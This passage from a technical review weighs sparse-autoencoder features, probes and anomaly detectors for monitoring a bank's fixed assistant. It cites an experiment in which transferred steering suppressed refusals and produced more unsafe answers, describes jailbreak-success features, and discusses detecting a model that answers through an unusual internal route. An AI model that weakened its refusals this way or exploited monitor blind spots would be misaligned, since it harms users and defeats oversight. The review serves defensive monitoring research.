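The steering was meant to suppress refusals, and Llama Guard classified the resulting answers as safe or unsafe. On three collections of harmful requests, steering through MATCHA produced more unsafe answers than steering through any other translator, with relative-depth matching second. This is direct evidence that an artefact built for one fixed model can change the behaviour of another. However, the bank would want to add a safeguard, not remove one as this experiment did. Reversing a direction that reduces refusals might increase them, but the bank would also need to know how many ordinary requests B would then refuse. Sudakov and colleagues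 warn that people could use the method to weaken safeguards, and recommend safety evaluation and access controls.

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues had already transferred interventions between models in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025). Sudakov and colleagues describe the method as fitting a map between one layer of each model. One test replaces an activation in the receiving model with one translated from the other model and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. Every pair of models needs its own map. Kim and colleagues cite the work as evidence that some models remain hard to align.

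Kim and colleagues tested how well one model can use another's translated state. They ran the lower half of one model, translated the activation at the last position and let the upper half of a second model predict the next token. The prediction matched the second model's normal one in 72% to 88% of cases, 7.5 to 27.2 percentage points more often than the two complete models agreed with each other. When the lower half came from Llama and the upper half from Qwen, the combined model introduced itself as Qwen. The translated state thus carried much of the text's content, while the second model determined how to continue. The experiment did not involve steering. Kim and colleagues also cite a negative result by Zhang and Xin (2026) as evidence that a close geometric match doesn't guarantee that the receiving model can use a translated state.

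Steering would probably also require the bank to repeat its safety tests, because they assess B's behaviour, which steering changes even though it leaves B's weights alone. The bank may have kept B fixed to avoid repeating those tests.

### Whether the features themselves recur

The monitors above depend on a combination of many numbers. The research group's dictionary describes A's activations more specifically, as consisting of particular features such as "financial fraud". If these features were facts about language or the world, we would expect a second dictionary to contain them too, especially one for the same model.

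Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this with SAEs that differed only in the *random seed*, which sets the starting weights. The SAEs learned substantially different features from the same data, according to Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. Lan and colleagues nevertheless found that the features span similar spaces, even across language models. Gerasimov and colleagues later offered a way to reconcile these findings. The features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and they cluster in small subspaces that training finds each time but divides into different features.

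To compare two dictionaries, researchers have to allow for the arbitrary order of their entries. Ghosh and colleagues pair each feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other so that the directions agree as closely as possible. With $D$ and $D'$ as the tables of feature directions, scaled to length 1, the remaining distance is

$$d(D, D') = \min_{P}\ \lVert D - D'P\rVert_F$$

where $P$ runs over all reorderings and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. They compute this for the encoder and for the decoder. Even if both choose the same partner for a feature, the two directions may be far apart, because a one-to-one pairing has to give every feature some partner. A strict match therefore also requires the directions to be close.

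Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of four designs were trained on three language models, each using between 5 million and 500 million token activations. For one design on Google's Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the features in the SAE trained on 5 million tokens had a strict match in the SAE trained on 500 million. For the SAE trained on 50 million tokens, the share was 29%. Most features in both smaller runs therefore had no strict match, even though the language model, layer and settings were the same.

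The smaller SAEs still worked about as well as the largest one in several respects. Their reconstruction was close, with only a modest gap at 5 million tokens, and their best single feature for a known concept identified it about as accurately. Automatic descriptions of features were sometimes better with less data. A dictionary can therefore pass the usual quality tests even though another training run would have produced different entries.

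Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on more and more data converge, up to the order of their features, if four conditions hold. The runs must share the same objective, the loss on the sample must approach the true loss, training must come close to the best solution, and all best solutions must contain the same features. More data helps with some of these conditions but can't guarantee the last one. If two dictionaries with different features both achieve the lowest loss, training may settle on either of them, however much data it receives.

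The SAE that Kim and colleagues trained on their shared space has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active on any input. When two models were given the same text, about 24 of the 32 active features were the same (an overlap of 0.59 to 0.61, measured as the number in common divided by the number active in either). Pairs that included OLMo did equally well, although OLMo was not used to train the SAE. One feature responded to number words in every model and another to nationalities. This does not contradict the earlier results, because there is only one dictionary here and the models had already learned to put the same text in nearly the same place. It shows that several models can share a dictionary, but two research groups training their own would probably still get different ones.

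### How a monitor can transfer when features do not

A small example shows why a monitor can survive a change of features. Suppose one dictionary has two features with directions $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0, 1)$, and a second training run produces $g_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $g_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$. The best pairing gives cosine similarities of 0.8, so a strict criterion of 0.9 would find no match at all. Yet both pairs span the same plane. A fraud monitor that reads the direction $w = (2, 1)$ can use either dictionary:

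$$w = 2f_1 + f_2 = 2.2\,g_1 - 0.4\,g_2$$

The monitor's output is the same in both cases if someone refits the weights. If the bank applied the old weights to the new features, it would be monitoring a different direction, $2g_1 + g_2 = (1, 2)$. The example is simplified, because a real SAE allows only positive strengths and few active features, but it illustrates the kind of ambiguity that Gerasimov and colleagues describe.

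Bakker and Louizos found something similar with anchors. They hid which anchor in one model corresponded to which in the other and tried to recover the pairs from the distances between anchors alone. They paired only 20.7% of the 600 anchors correctly, compared with 0.16% for random pairing. A safety probe still scored 79.0% with the recovered pairs, compared with 83.2% with the true pairs and 54.8% with random ones, probably because wrongly paired anchors often had similar meanings and so gave the probe roughly the right angles. The result was weaker between model families, especially on Toxic-chat, where the procedure recovered only 5.3% of the pairs and the probe scored 68.8% instead of 84.6%.

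A monitor can therefore transfer only if the two models arrange texts similarly along the one direction it reads. Transferring individual features also requires both models, or both dictionaries, to divide the space in the same way. This is a reason to translate B's activations into A's existing coordinates rather than train a new dictionary for B and look for matching entries. For the same reason, the bank should keep the exact version of the dictionary it started with. If the research group retrains its SAE and sends an update, feature 19,604 may no longer represent anything the detector has learned to use, even if the new dictionary scores just as well.

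Unfamiliar messages are harder to handle this way, because the bank has no labelled direction to carry over. It could translate B's activations and use the reconstruction error of A's SAE as the alarm. But a translator learns from familiar text, and its errors may grow on unfamiliar messages, so a high reconstruction error could come from either the message or the translator. The translator could also turn an unusual activation in B into an ordinary one in A, and then the alarm would not go off.

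## Tests of sparse autoencoder features for flagging unfamiliar inputs

Besides reconstruction error, a detector can use the number of active SAE features, since an SAE may use more features to represent a kind of activation that was rare in its training data. This count doesn't help with a top-k SAE, which keeps the same number of features on every input. A detector can also give extra weight to features that rarely fire, or compare the strengths of all the features with the typical pattern for a familiar kind of input. That comparison may reveal common features in an unusual combination.

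### A score for three messages

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine reconstruction error with the number and rarity of the active features in an *energy score*:

$$F(h) = \frac{\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which that feature fires. The logarithm comes from information theory. If features fired independently, the negative log-probability of a set of active features would equal a constant plus the sum of $\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$ over that set. The energy score also multiplies each term by $z_i$. A feature that fires on half the training examples adds nothing to the score, and a more common one lowers it.

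Suppose $s$ is 0.5 and A's dictionary contains features for bank cards ($p$ = 20%), loss or theft (10%), limits on an amount (5%), Portuguese (0.5%), the heart (0.2%) and medicines (0.1%). With invented strengths and errors, three messages to the bank get these scores:

| Message | Active features and their strengths | Error divided by $s$ | Rarity term | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lost card, in English | Bank card 2, loss 1 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
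| A lost card, in Portuguese | Bank card 2, loss 1, Portuguese 1.5 | 1.0 | 12.9 | 13.9 |
| The dose of a heart drug | Limit 1, medicine 1, heart 0.5 | 3.0 | 13.0 | 16.0 |

A threshold of 10 flags the question about the drug, but it also flags the Portuguese report of a lost card, which the bank wants B to answer. Raising the threshold to 15 would fix this example. But if the Portuguese feature had a strength of 2 instead of 1.5, the lost card report would score 16.6, higher than the drug question. This can happen because the score adds up everything unusual about a message, whether or not it matters to the bank.

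### Image classifiers

The most systematic comparisons use image classifiers, because the public library OpenOOD supplies test datasets and implementations of older detectors. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) started from two fixed networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and the convolutional network ResNet-50. They trained a top-k SAE on the activations of each of four layers, using only ImageNet's training images. Each SAE had 2,048 features for ViT-B/16 and 1,024 for ResNet-50.

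Their method, SAID, stores the average feature vector $\mu_{c,l}$ for every class $c$ and layer $l$. For a new image, the classifier first picks a class $\hat c$. The score is the average cosine similarity between the image's features and the stored averages for that class:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \frac{z_l \cdot \mu_{\hat c,l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{\hat c,l}\rVert}$$

An image with a low score counts as unfamiliar. Karmacharya and colleagues compared SAID with seven detectors that don't use SAEs, on eight datasets with semantic shift. They report both the AUROC and FPR95. In the image studies, FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector misses when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. We call it the miss rate to avoid confusion with the false-positive rate defined earlier, which is fixed at 5% here.

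On the transformer, SAID averaged an AUROC of 92.4% and a miss rate of 26.4%. The best averages among the older detectors were 89.4% and 33.9%. On ResNet-50, SAID's AUROC was 89.6%, against 89.3% for the ViM detector. ViM had the lower miss rate there, at 29.3% against SAID's 30.5%.

Most of SAID's advantage on the transformer came from images that look nothing like ImageNet photographs. It averaged 98.3% on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and medical images from COVID-19 patients, compared with 94.3% for the best older detector. SAID also did clearly better on close-ups of textures. On the other four datasets, SSB-Hard, NINCO, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, it averaged 87.3%, compared with 87.0% for RMDS, a detector based on distances to class averages. SSB-Hard and NINCO contain objects close to the ImageNet classes, and SAID missed 83.8% of the unfamiliar images in SSB-Hard. SAID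 did worse on SSB-Hard with ResNet-50, where its AUROC was 64.3%, compared with 72.5% for the best older method.

Using several layers instead of only the last improved SAID on every dataset, including three with covariate shift. On those three, SAID also had the best average AUROC for both networks. But another detector, which measures the distance to the nearest training examples, improved even more with the extra layers, and it improved with raw activations as well as with SAE features. Part of SAID's success may therefore come from the layers it uses. SAID still had higher scores overall, and it stores only one average for each class at each layer.

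Karmacharya and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 to label the features and judge whether the labels of the most active ones fitted each image. The labels fitted familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones, especially in later layers. When a bank employee reviews an alarm, a feature's label may therefore be wrong for the messages that triggered the alarm.

### A second score on the same transformer

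*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) used the same kind of transformer but only its final summary vector, from which the classifier picks a class. The top-k SAE, also trained on ImageNet, had 7,680 features, of which 128 stayed active. Training took about 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

They found that unfamiliar images activate many of the typical features of the class the network assigns them to, but more weakly and evenly than real members of the class do. Their score, the *energy profile divergence*, measures the second difference. For each class it takes the 15% of features with the highest average strength and turns their averages into shares $Q_i$ that add up to 1. It does the same with the new image's strengths, which gives $P_i$, and computes

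$$D(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Suppose a class has three such features with typical shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. A familiar image with shares of 55%, 35% and 10% scores 0.006. An unfamiliar one with shares of 34%, 33% and 33% scores 0.23. Dividing by the total removes information about how strong the response is overall, so an image whose features are all faint but in the usual proportions would pass.

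On five datasets, the method had an average miss rate of 41.0%, lower than the established OpenOOD detectors, including RMDS at 43.4%. RMDS had a slightly higher AUROC (87.6% against 87.3%). With Swin-T, another vision transformer, the two methods' miss rates were almost equal. When CIFAR-100, a smaller image collection, served as the familiar data, ViM did better than the method on both measures.

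Oh and colleagues also tested MDS++, a recent detector that doesn't use an SAE. It normalises the network's features and measures distances to class averages. Averaged over the five datasets, MDS++ beat their method on both measures. Karmacharya and colleagues didn't include MDS++, but they used the same five datasets with ViT-B/16, and their scores for older detectors nearly match those of Oh and colleagues, so the two papers' results can be roughly compared.

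Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, take the strength of such detectors as their starting point. They use the SAE to produce an additional signal for unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones, which researchers call *near-OOD* inputs. Two images of the same class share few of their active features, with an average overlap of only about 9%, so Shin and Kim fix a set of 16 features for each class, the most active ones on average. The directions of these features span a 16-dimensional subspace. If $Q_c$ is a set of perpendicular unit vectors for that subspace, $x$ is the network's normalised activation, $b$ is the SAE's offset, and $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the mean and covariance of the class within the subspace, the signal is

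$$m(x) = \big\lVert \Sigma_{\hat c}^{-1/2}\big(Q_{\hat c}^\top (x-b) - \mu_{\hat c}\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

The covariance gives more weight to deviations along axes where the class normally varies little. A deviation of 0.5 contributes 0.25 along an axis with a standard deviation of 1, but 25 along an axis with a standard deviation of 0.1. Shin and Kim put this signal and an existing detector's score on a common scale, then add half the signal to the score.

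In tests with 18 detectors on seven fixed ImageNet classifiers, the method raised near-OOD AUROC in all 126 combinations. Weak detectors improved most. The AUROC of MDS++ on ViT-B/16 rose from 79.9% to 81.1% on near-OOD images but fell from 93.3% to 92.3% on images further from the training data, so its overall average hardly changed.

The table shows averages over SSB-Hard, NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O for ViT-B/16. MDS++ appears twice because the two groups made their own measurements.

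| Detector | Uses an SAE | AUROC | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAID (Karmacharya and colleagues) | Yes | 88.9% | 38.8% |
| Energy profile divergence (Oh and colleagues) | Yes | 87.3% | 41.0% |
| MDS++ with the subspace signal (Shin and Kim) | Yes | 87.8% | 41.5% |
| MDS++ (Oh and colleagues) | No | 88.7% | 39.5% |
| MDS++ (Shin and Kim) | No | 87.9% | 41.2% |

The differences are small, and an SAE is clearly not necessary for this level of performance. Shin and Kim tested the SAE's contribution more directly by replacing the 16 features. Sixteen random SAE features gave MDS++ essentially no near-OOD gain, so the choice of features matters. But directions from principal component analysis, a standard method that finds where a class's activations vary most, worked slightly better than the SAE's on two of the three main networks, while the SAE did better on ResNet-50 (78.2% against 76.7%).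 Shin and Kim recommend the SAE because its results were more consistent across all seven networks, and they do not claim that people can interpret its features.

All of these detectors need a classifier to first predict the input's class. B has no list of classes, so the bank would have to sort familiar messages into categories, such as lost cards and loan applications, and train a small classifier to predict a message's category.

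### Typos and jailbreaks

Suresh and colleagues first tested a language model whose training data they controlled. They trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories without typos, then trained an SAE with 4,096 features on each of the model's eight layers. They then altered one letter in a growing share of the words. When every word contained a typo, the number of different features active over a story rose by nearly 30% in the sixth layer. The model processes text letter by letter, so the typos could not change how it divided words into tokens.

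With typos in half the words, the average energy score rose from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of clean text. The bank can't determine from an average difference like this how many ordinary messages it would have to flag to catch most of the unusual ones.

Some evidence suggests that the energy score measures something useful. Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on stories with typos, grouped by energy score. Training on stories scoring above the 70th percentile gave a loss more than 3% lower than training on the lowest-scoring tenth. The score was almost uncorrelated with two common measures of unfamiliarity, entropy and Mahalanobis distance, and was better than either for selecting training examples.

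For a larger test, Suresh and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and an SAE that Goodfire had already trained on the model's 19th layer. They did not train either one further for this test. Adding more typos to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, again activated more features. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. They conclude that the model infers spurious concepts. That may be right, but Llama's tokens are usually longer than a letter, so a typo can split a word into more tokens, and this alone could activate more features. Some of the extra features might also correctly represent the misspelling.

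The drop in accuracy makes it less clear when the bank's detector should raise an alarm. B should normally answer a report of a lost card even if it is badly typed. But if B were as sensitive to bad typing as Llama is, its answer would be less reliable, and an alarm would be justified.

Suresh and colleagues also studied *jailbreaks*, prompts written to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. They ran 9,938 of them through Llama and had another model judge which ones succeeded. Of the 100 features most correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active on the last token of successful prompts, compared with 5.3 for unsuccessful ones. Some difference was inevitable because they chose these features for their correlation with success. The total number of active features was also higher for successful prompts, which is better evidence because that count includes all features,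 not just the chosen ones.

Both groups were jailbreaks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the feature count can separate jailbreaks from ordinary messages. The lay summary of *At the Edge of Understanding* describes the framework as a way to audit models in real time, before they produce a response. A bank using it this way would need to know the false-positive rate on its own customers' messages. Suresh and colleagues also used the features to fine-tune Llama, which cut the success rate of jailbreaks on unseen prompts from 46% to 7%. A bank that can't change B couldn't do this.

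### Requests outside an assistant's scope

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) comes closest to the first thing the bank wanted. In its setting, a company has an assistant for a limited range of tasks. The company has examples of suitable requests but none of unsuitable ones, and a detector must decide whether a new request is in scope.

They ran requests through Gemma 2, in versions with two and nine billion parameters, and applied ready-made SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer. The models and SAEs stayed fixed. For each layer, they averaged the feature strengths over the request, removed features that fire on too many texts in general, and kept the ten strongest. They then counted how often feature $i$ in one layer occurred together with feature $j$ in the next. If $C(i,j)$ is that count, $N(i)$ is the total of all such counts for $i$,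 $D$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ is a small constant, the estimated probability of the transition is

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{C(i,j) + \alpha}{N(i) + \alpha D}$$

The anomaly score is the average of $-\log p(j \mid i)$ over all pairs of active features in neighbouring layers. If $N(i)$ is 1,000, $D$ is 16,000 and $\alpha$ is 0.01, a transition that occurred 80 times among the suitable requests contributes 2.7, and one that never occurred contributes 11.7. A request can therefore look unusual even if each of its features is common among suitable requests.

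The comparison method, a *likelihood ratio*, needs more training. It fine-tunes a copy of the language model on suitable requests, then compares the probabilities that the copy and the original assign to a new request. The table shows AUROC in percent. In the first two rows, the in-scope texts are posts from 20 Newsgroups, an archive of online discussions. In the other rows, the in-scope and out-of-scope texts come from the same collection. The row for news topics averages four runs, one with each topic in scope.

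| In-scope and out-of-scope texts | SAE, 2B | SAE, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts and SST-2 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Newsgroup posts and IMDB | 91.7 | 95.4 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 92.0 | 85.3 | 76.5 | 75.3 |
| Assistant requests (ROSTD) | 95.3 | 94.5 | 97.3 | 95.5 |
| Assistant requests (SNIPS) | 97.0 | 90.0 | 97.5 | 98.0 |
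| 150 kinds of request (CLINC150) | 73.9 | 83.6 | 86.6 | 84.9 |

The SAE method separated news topics much better but did worse or about the same elsewhere. The larger Gemma model did worse than the smaller one on three of the four collections in the lower rows, so a larger model for A would not necessarily help the bank.

The CLINC150 result is the most worrying for the bank, because that dataset's many specific requests include banking queries. When the detector for the smaller model caught 95% of the out-of-scope requests, it also flagged 83% of the suitable ones (the false-positive rate). Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that the SAE's features are too coarse, so many different requests activate the same few. They didn't test larger dictionaries, which might help.

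Some of the other mistakes are easier to excuse. When business news was in scope, the science and technology articles that the detector accepted most readily included reports on Gateway's and Intel's quarterly results, which a reader would probably also consider business news.

Shaheen and Mendelson also tried one of their other sequence models on the strongest raw activations instead of SAE features. The AUROC on news topics fell from 91.2% to 75.3%. This supports using an SAE within their method. However, reducing a raw activation to a list of its largest entries loses much of its information, and a detector designed for raw activations might do better.

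### Unusual routes to ordinary answers

Suppose a customer asks whether a payment has arrived, and B replies that it has. B normally takes this answer from the account record, but this time it repeats a claim in the customer's message instead. Both the question and the answer look ordinary, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs has nothing unusual to flag.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for such cases by checking whether a model produced an output through an unusual internal process. A detector records the model's activations, or quantities derived from them, on a set of trusted examples, then flags new cases in which these fall outside their normal pattern. The method needs no labelled examples of misbehaviour. An input detector can also flag a strange message that this method does not, because B processes the message normally.

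Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea at the research organisation EleutherAI. They were concerned with models that respond to factors their supervisors don't know about. They trained detectors on normal cases and used them to flag test cases that differed substantially from the training ones. They tried many internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated the cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They thought the technique might suit low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses would probably require better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

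The later comparison of successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks is relevant to the same question, because both groups consist of adversarial prompts, sorted by how the model responded. But Suresh and colleagues used labels to find the features that distinguished the groups, and an anomaly detector would not have those labels.

The bank needs B's own activations for this kind of monitoring, because A's features for the payment question and the reply would not show whether B consulted the account record.

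### The dictionary's own gaps

A high score may also come from a gap in the SAE's training data. Goodfire trained its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of chatbot conversations, while Llama was trained on far more varied text. An old legal contract could therefore be familiar to Llama and still produce a large reconstruction error. Suresh and colleagues assume that the SAE approximates the model's activations well, which might not hold for such a contract.

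The reverse can also happen if the SAE's training data contained many medical questions. The feature for medicines would then be common, and the drug question would get a low score even though the bank's assistant has never handled such a question.

The image studies largely avoid this problem because their SAEs learned from the same images that defined what was familiar. The bank could partly copy this approach by asking the research group to train a new SAE on A's activations for the bank's own messages. The new dictionary would lack features for heart drugs, which should make a question about them harder to reconstruct, but it would also have no accurate label to explain the alarm. Keeping the general dictionary and recomputing $p_i$, $s$ and the threshold on familiar messages takes less work. This corrects for features rare in chatbot conversations but common at the bank. It can't restore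 distinctions the dictionary never learned, which may have been the problem with CLINC150.

### Features from a separately trained network

In each of these experiments, the SAE belonged to the network that processed the inputs. None of them tested whether a detector for B that used A's features could predict B's mistakes. How far the results apply to B depends on what the bank wants to know.

If the bank only wants to know whether a message resembles earlier ones, sparse autoencoder features carry over fairly well. Shaheen and Mendelson used neither an assistant's answers nor its activations. Their Gemma model could read messages separately before they reach any assistant, so the study is a reasonable preview of what A could do for the bank. It suggests that A would detect broad changes of subject well but do poorly among many narrow subjects. The energy score and the feature count have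 the further advantage of not needing a second dictionary with the same features. Suresh and colleagues found that the energy results were stable across SAEs with different starting weights.

Whether a message is unfamiliar to B is harder to tell, but the typo experiments offer a little evidence. The same kinds of typos that activated more features in Llama also lowered the accuracy of two OpenAI models whose internals Suresh and colleagues could not see. With typos in 5% of the words, GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9% and GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3% to 86.5%. An alarm based on Llama's features could therefore have given some warning of the OpenAI models' errors. However, the comparison is between levels of typos, so a spell-checker would have given the same warning. The bank would need to know whether, among messages with equally good spelling, B makes more errors on those that score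 high in A.

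## Tests of features as classifiers when the data change

Suppose the bank also wants to catch customers who ask B for help with fraud. It has a few thousand labelled messages from past conversations, but fraudsters will word next year's requests differently. The bank needs a classifier that gives the same answer when the wording, language or subject changes but the intent doesn't, unlike a detector of unfamiliar inputs, which should react when a message is new.

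The usual tool is a *dense probe*, a linear probe that uses every entry of an activation. It has thousands of weights, so it may fit accidental patterns in its training data. If most of the bank's fraud examples happen to mention gift cards, the probe may learn to detect gift cards. A *sparse probe* uses only a few SAE features. If SAE features match the concepts the model uses, a probe limited to a few of them should rely on the relevant concept rather than on accidental patterns. Several research groups have tested this hypothesis, nearly always taking the SAE features and the dense probe's activations from the same model.

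### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested the hypothesis on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They kept the model fixed and used probes on activations from its 20th layer to classify whether a prompt had harmful intent, regardless of whether Gemma would refuse it.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, Smith and colleagues put some harmful requests inside jailbreaks. They also turned some harmful texts into harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. A probe that relied on dangerous words would misclassify these requests. The out-of-distribution set used other collections, along with jailbreaks and harmless rewordings not used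 in training. There were 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

The dense probe had an AUROC of 100% on the training and validation data and 99.9% on the out-of-distribution set. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. Sparse probes with about 20 features fitted it and did nearly perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse than the dense probe on the out-of-distribution set. The team had expected them to do better there. Because the dense probe's score was already so high, the test could not have shown a visible advantage for sparse probes.

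One possible reason for the gap was that the SAEs were trained on general text and not on Gemma's own chats. Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuned the existing ones. Both approaches helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap.

They suspect a mixture of causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not produce a good sparse probe. The SAEs may also have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them badly, which better training might fix. An SAE can also contain features for accidental patterns as well as the real signal, so limiting a probe to a few features doesn't ensure that it picks the right ones.

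After this result, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Other groups had also reported negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and the clear successes were mostly in narrow settings. The probing test alone would not have persuaded the team. They still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring mysterious failures in models.

### How reconstruction can discard a useful direction

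Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$ instead of the activation $h$. With the original SAE, this lowered the AUROC by 0.2 percentage points on familiar test data and by 4.8 points on the out-of-distribution set. With the fine-tuned SAE, the losses were 0.2 and 3.9 points. The reconstruction had left out information useful for classifying the new data. The small number of features can't explain the loss, because these probes could use every feature.

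An SAE is trained to reduce reconstruction error, which favours directions along which activations vary a lot, but a direction with little variance can still separate two classes perfectly. Suppose each activation vector has two entries. The first is 5 for short messages and 15 for long ones, and the second is 1 for requests to help with fraud and −1 for everything else. All four combinations are equally common in the SAE's training data, and the dictionary has room for one feature.

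With a feature in the direction (1, 0), the SAE can reconstruct the first entry exactly and replace the second with its average, 0, so the squared error is always 1. With a feature in the direction (0, 1), it can reconstruct the second entry exactly and replace the first with its average, 10, so the squared error is 25. Training therefore produces the length feature, since no other single direction gives a lower error. The reconstruction keeps 25/26 (96%) of the variance but no information about fraud. A probe for fraud can reach an AUROC of 100% on the original activations but gets 50% on the reconstruction.

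This loss can go unnoticed on familiar data. Suppose 90% of the fraud requests in the bank's labelled messages are long and 90% of the other messages are short. A classifier that receives only the length feature has an AUROC of 90% on these messages, but its AUROC drops to 50% once fraud requests are as short as the other messages. To separate all the labelled messages, a probe on the original activations must give the second entry more than five times the weight of the first. Such a probe keeps working when the lengths change.

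A real dictionary has thousands of features, but only a few can be active on any input. A feature that would remove an error of 1 may therefore be left inactive in favor of features that would remove an error of 25.

In *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (2026), Rahman gives this explanation for the results of SAEGuardBench, a benchmark of eight detection methods on six datasets. The table compares probes on raw activations with probes on SAE features from the same model.

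| Model | AUROC, raw activations | AUROC, SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 92.2% | 70.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 94.9% |

Rahman examined the part of activation space that carries the safety signal. One axis in that part accounted for 13% of the variance in the SAE's reconstruction but 58% of the variance in the *residual*, which is what the SAE failed to reconstruct.

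The gap for Llama-3.3-70B, 5.1 percentage points, is close to the out-of-distribution loss in DeepMind's test, but the other three gaps are much larger. Gaps that large need confirmation, since the benchmark is a preprint by a single author. Llama-3.1-8B also scored slightly below chance. A classifier that no longer detects its target should score around 50%, so another problem may have contributed, such as a pattern that reversed between datasets.

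A signal found in the residual may also be present in the features. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), preliminary work from Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found that a classifier could do about as well with the residual alone as with the features or the full activations. They suggest that the sparsity penalty makes each feature's strength too low, leaving a remnant of every feature in the residual. DeepMind's comparison is better evidence that the features lose information, because it directly measured how much worse a probe became without the residual.

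### Tests on many datasets

Sparse probes might be poorly suited to detecting harmful intent in particular. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes/no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their results are for Gemma-2-9B with ready-made SAEs. To build a sparse probe, they computed each feature's average strength in each class, kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most, and fitted a linear classifier to them.

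With enough different SAEs, one of them will beat the dense probe on any given test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined a practitioner who tries several methods on each task and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They compared the test scores of two such practitioners, one with five standard methods and one who could also use SAE probes. With plenty of balanced data, the second chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than the first.

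They then made the tasks harder, because the features' built-in structure might matter more when the data are poor. They used as few as two training examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or mislabelled up to half of the examples. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. An earlier post on the same project, which other researchers have cited, had reported an advantage with small or badly labelled datasets. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels call the newer results "substantially more negative".

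Eight of the tasks came with a covariate shift, such as a translation into another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The SAE probes often generalised worse than dense probes under these shifts. To find out why, Kantamneni and colleagues took the eight strongest features for three of these tasks and had a language model rank them by relevance. For detecting the phrase "living room", the highest-ranked feature responded to mentions of living rooms and the lowest-ranked to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the highest-ranked feature raised the AUROC on the shifted data by 2.4 percentage points for this task and by 5.2 points for a question-answering task. For recognising politicians, they concluded that the probe needed all eight. Sparse probes can therefore learn accidental patterns too, and reading the feature labels helps to remove some of them.

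Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied a more abstract property, whether a model has what it needs to answer a question. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions about them, to choose single features from an SAE for Gemma 2. They then tested these features on other kinds of question, including equations with unknown variables and questions about the age of real or obscure "celebrities".

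On SQuAD itself, the best features were about 80% accurate and dense probes about 90%. Neither was reliable on the other datasets. With activations from layer 31, both did well on equations. Some features also did well on celebrities, where the dense probe did badly, but the features failed on a set of yes/no questions. Adding more features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

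Heindrich and colleagues also found features at layer 20 that worked well on the yes/no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but these were not the ones they had selected using the SQuAD examples. Similarly, A's dictionary may well contain a feature that would detect next year's fraud, but the bank might choose a different one based on last year's labels.

### Finding accidental patterns before training

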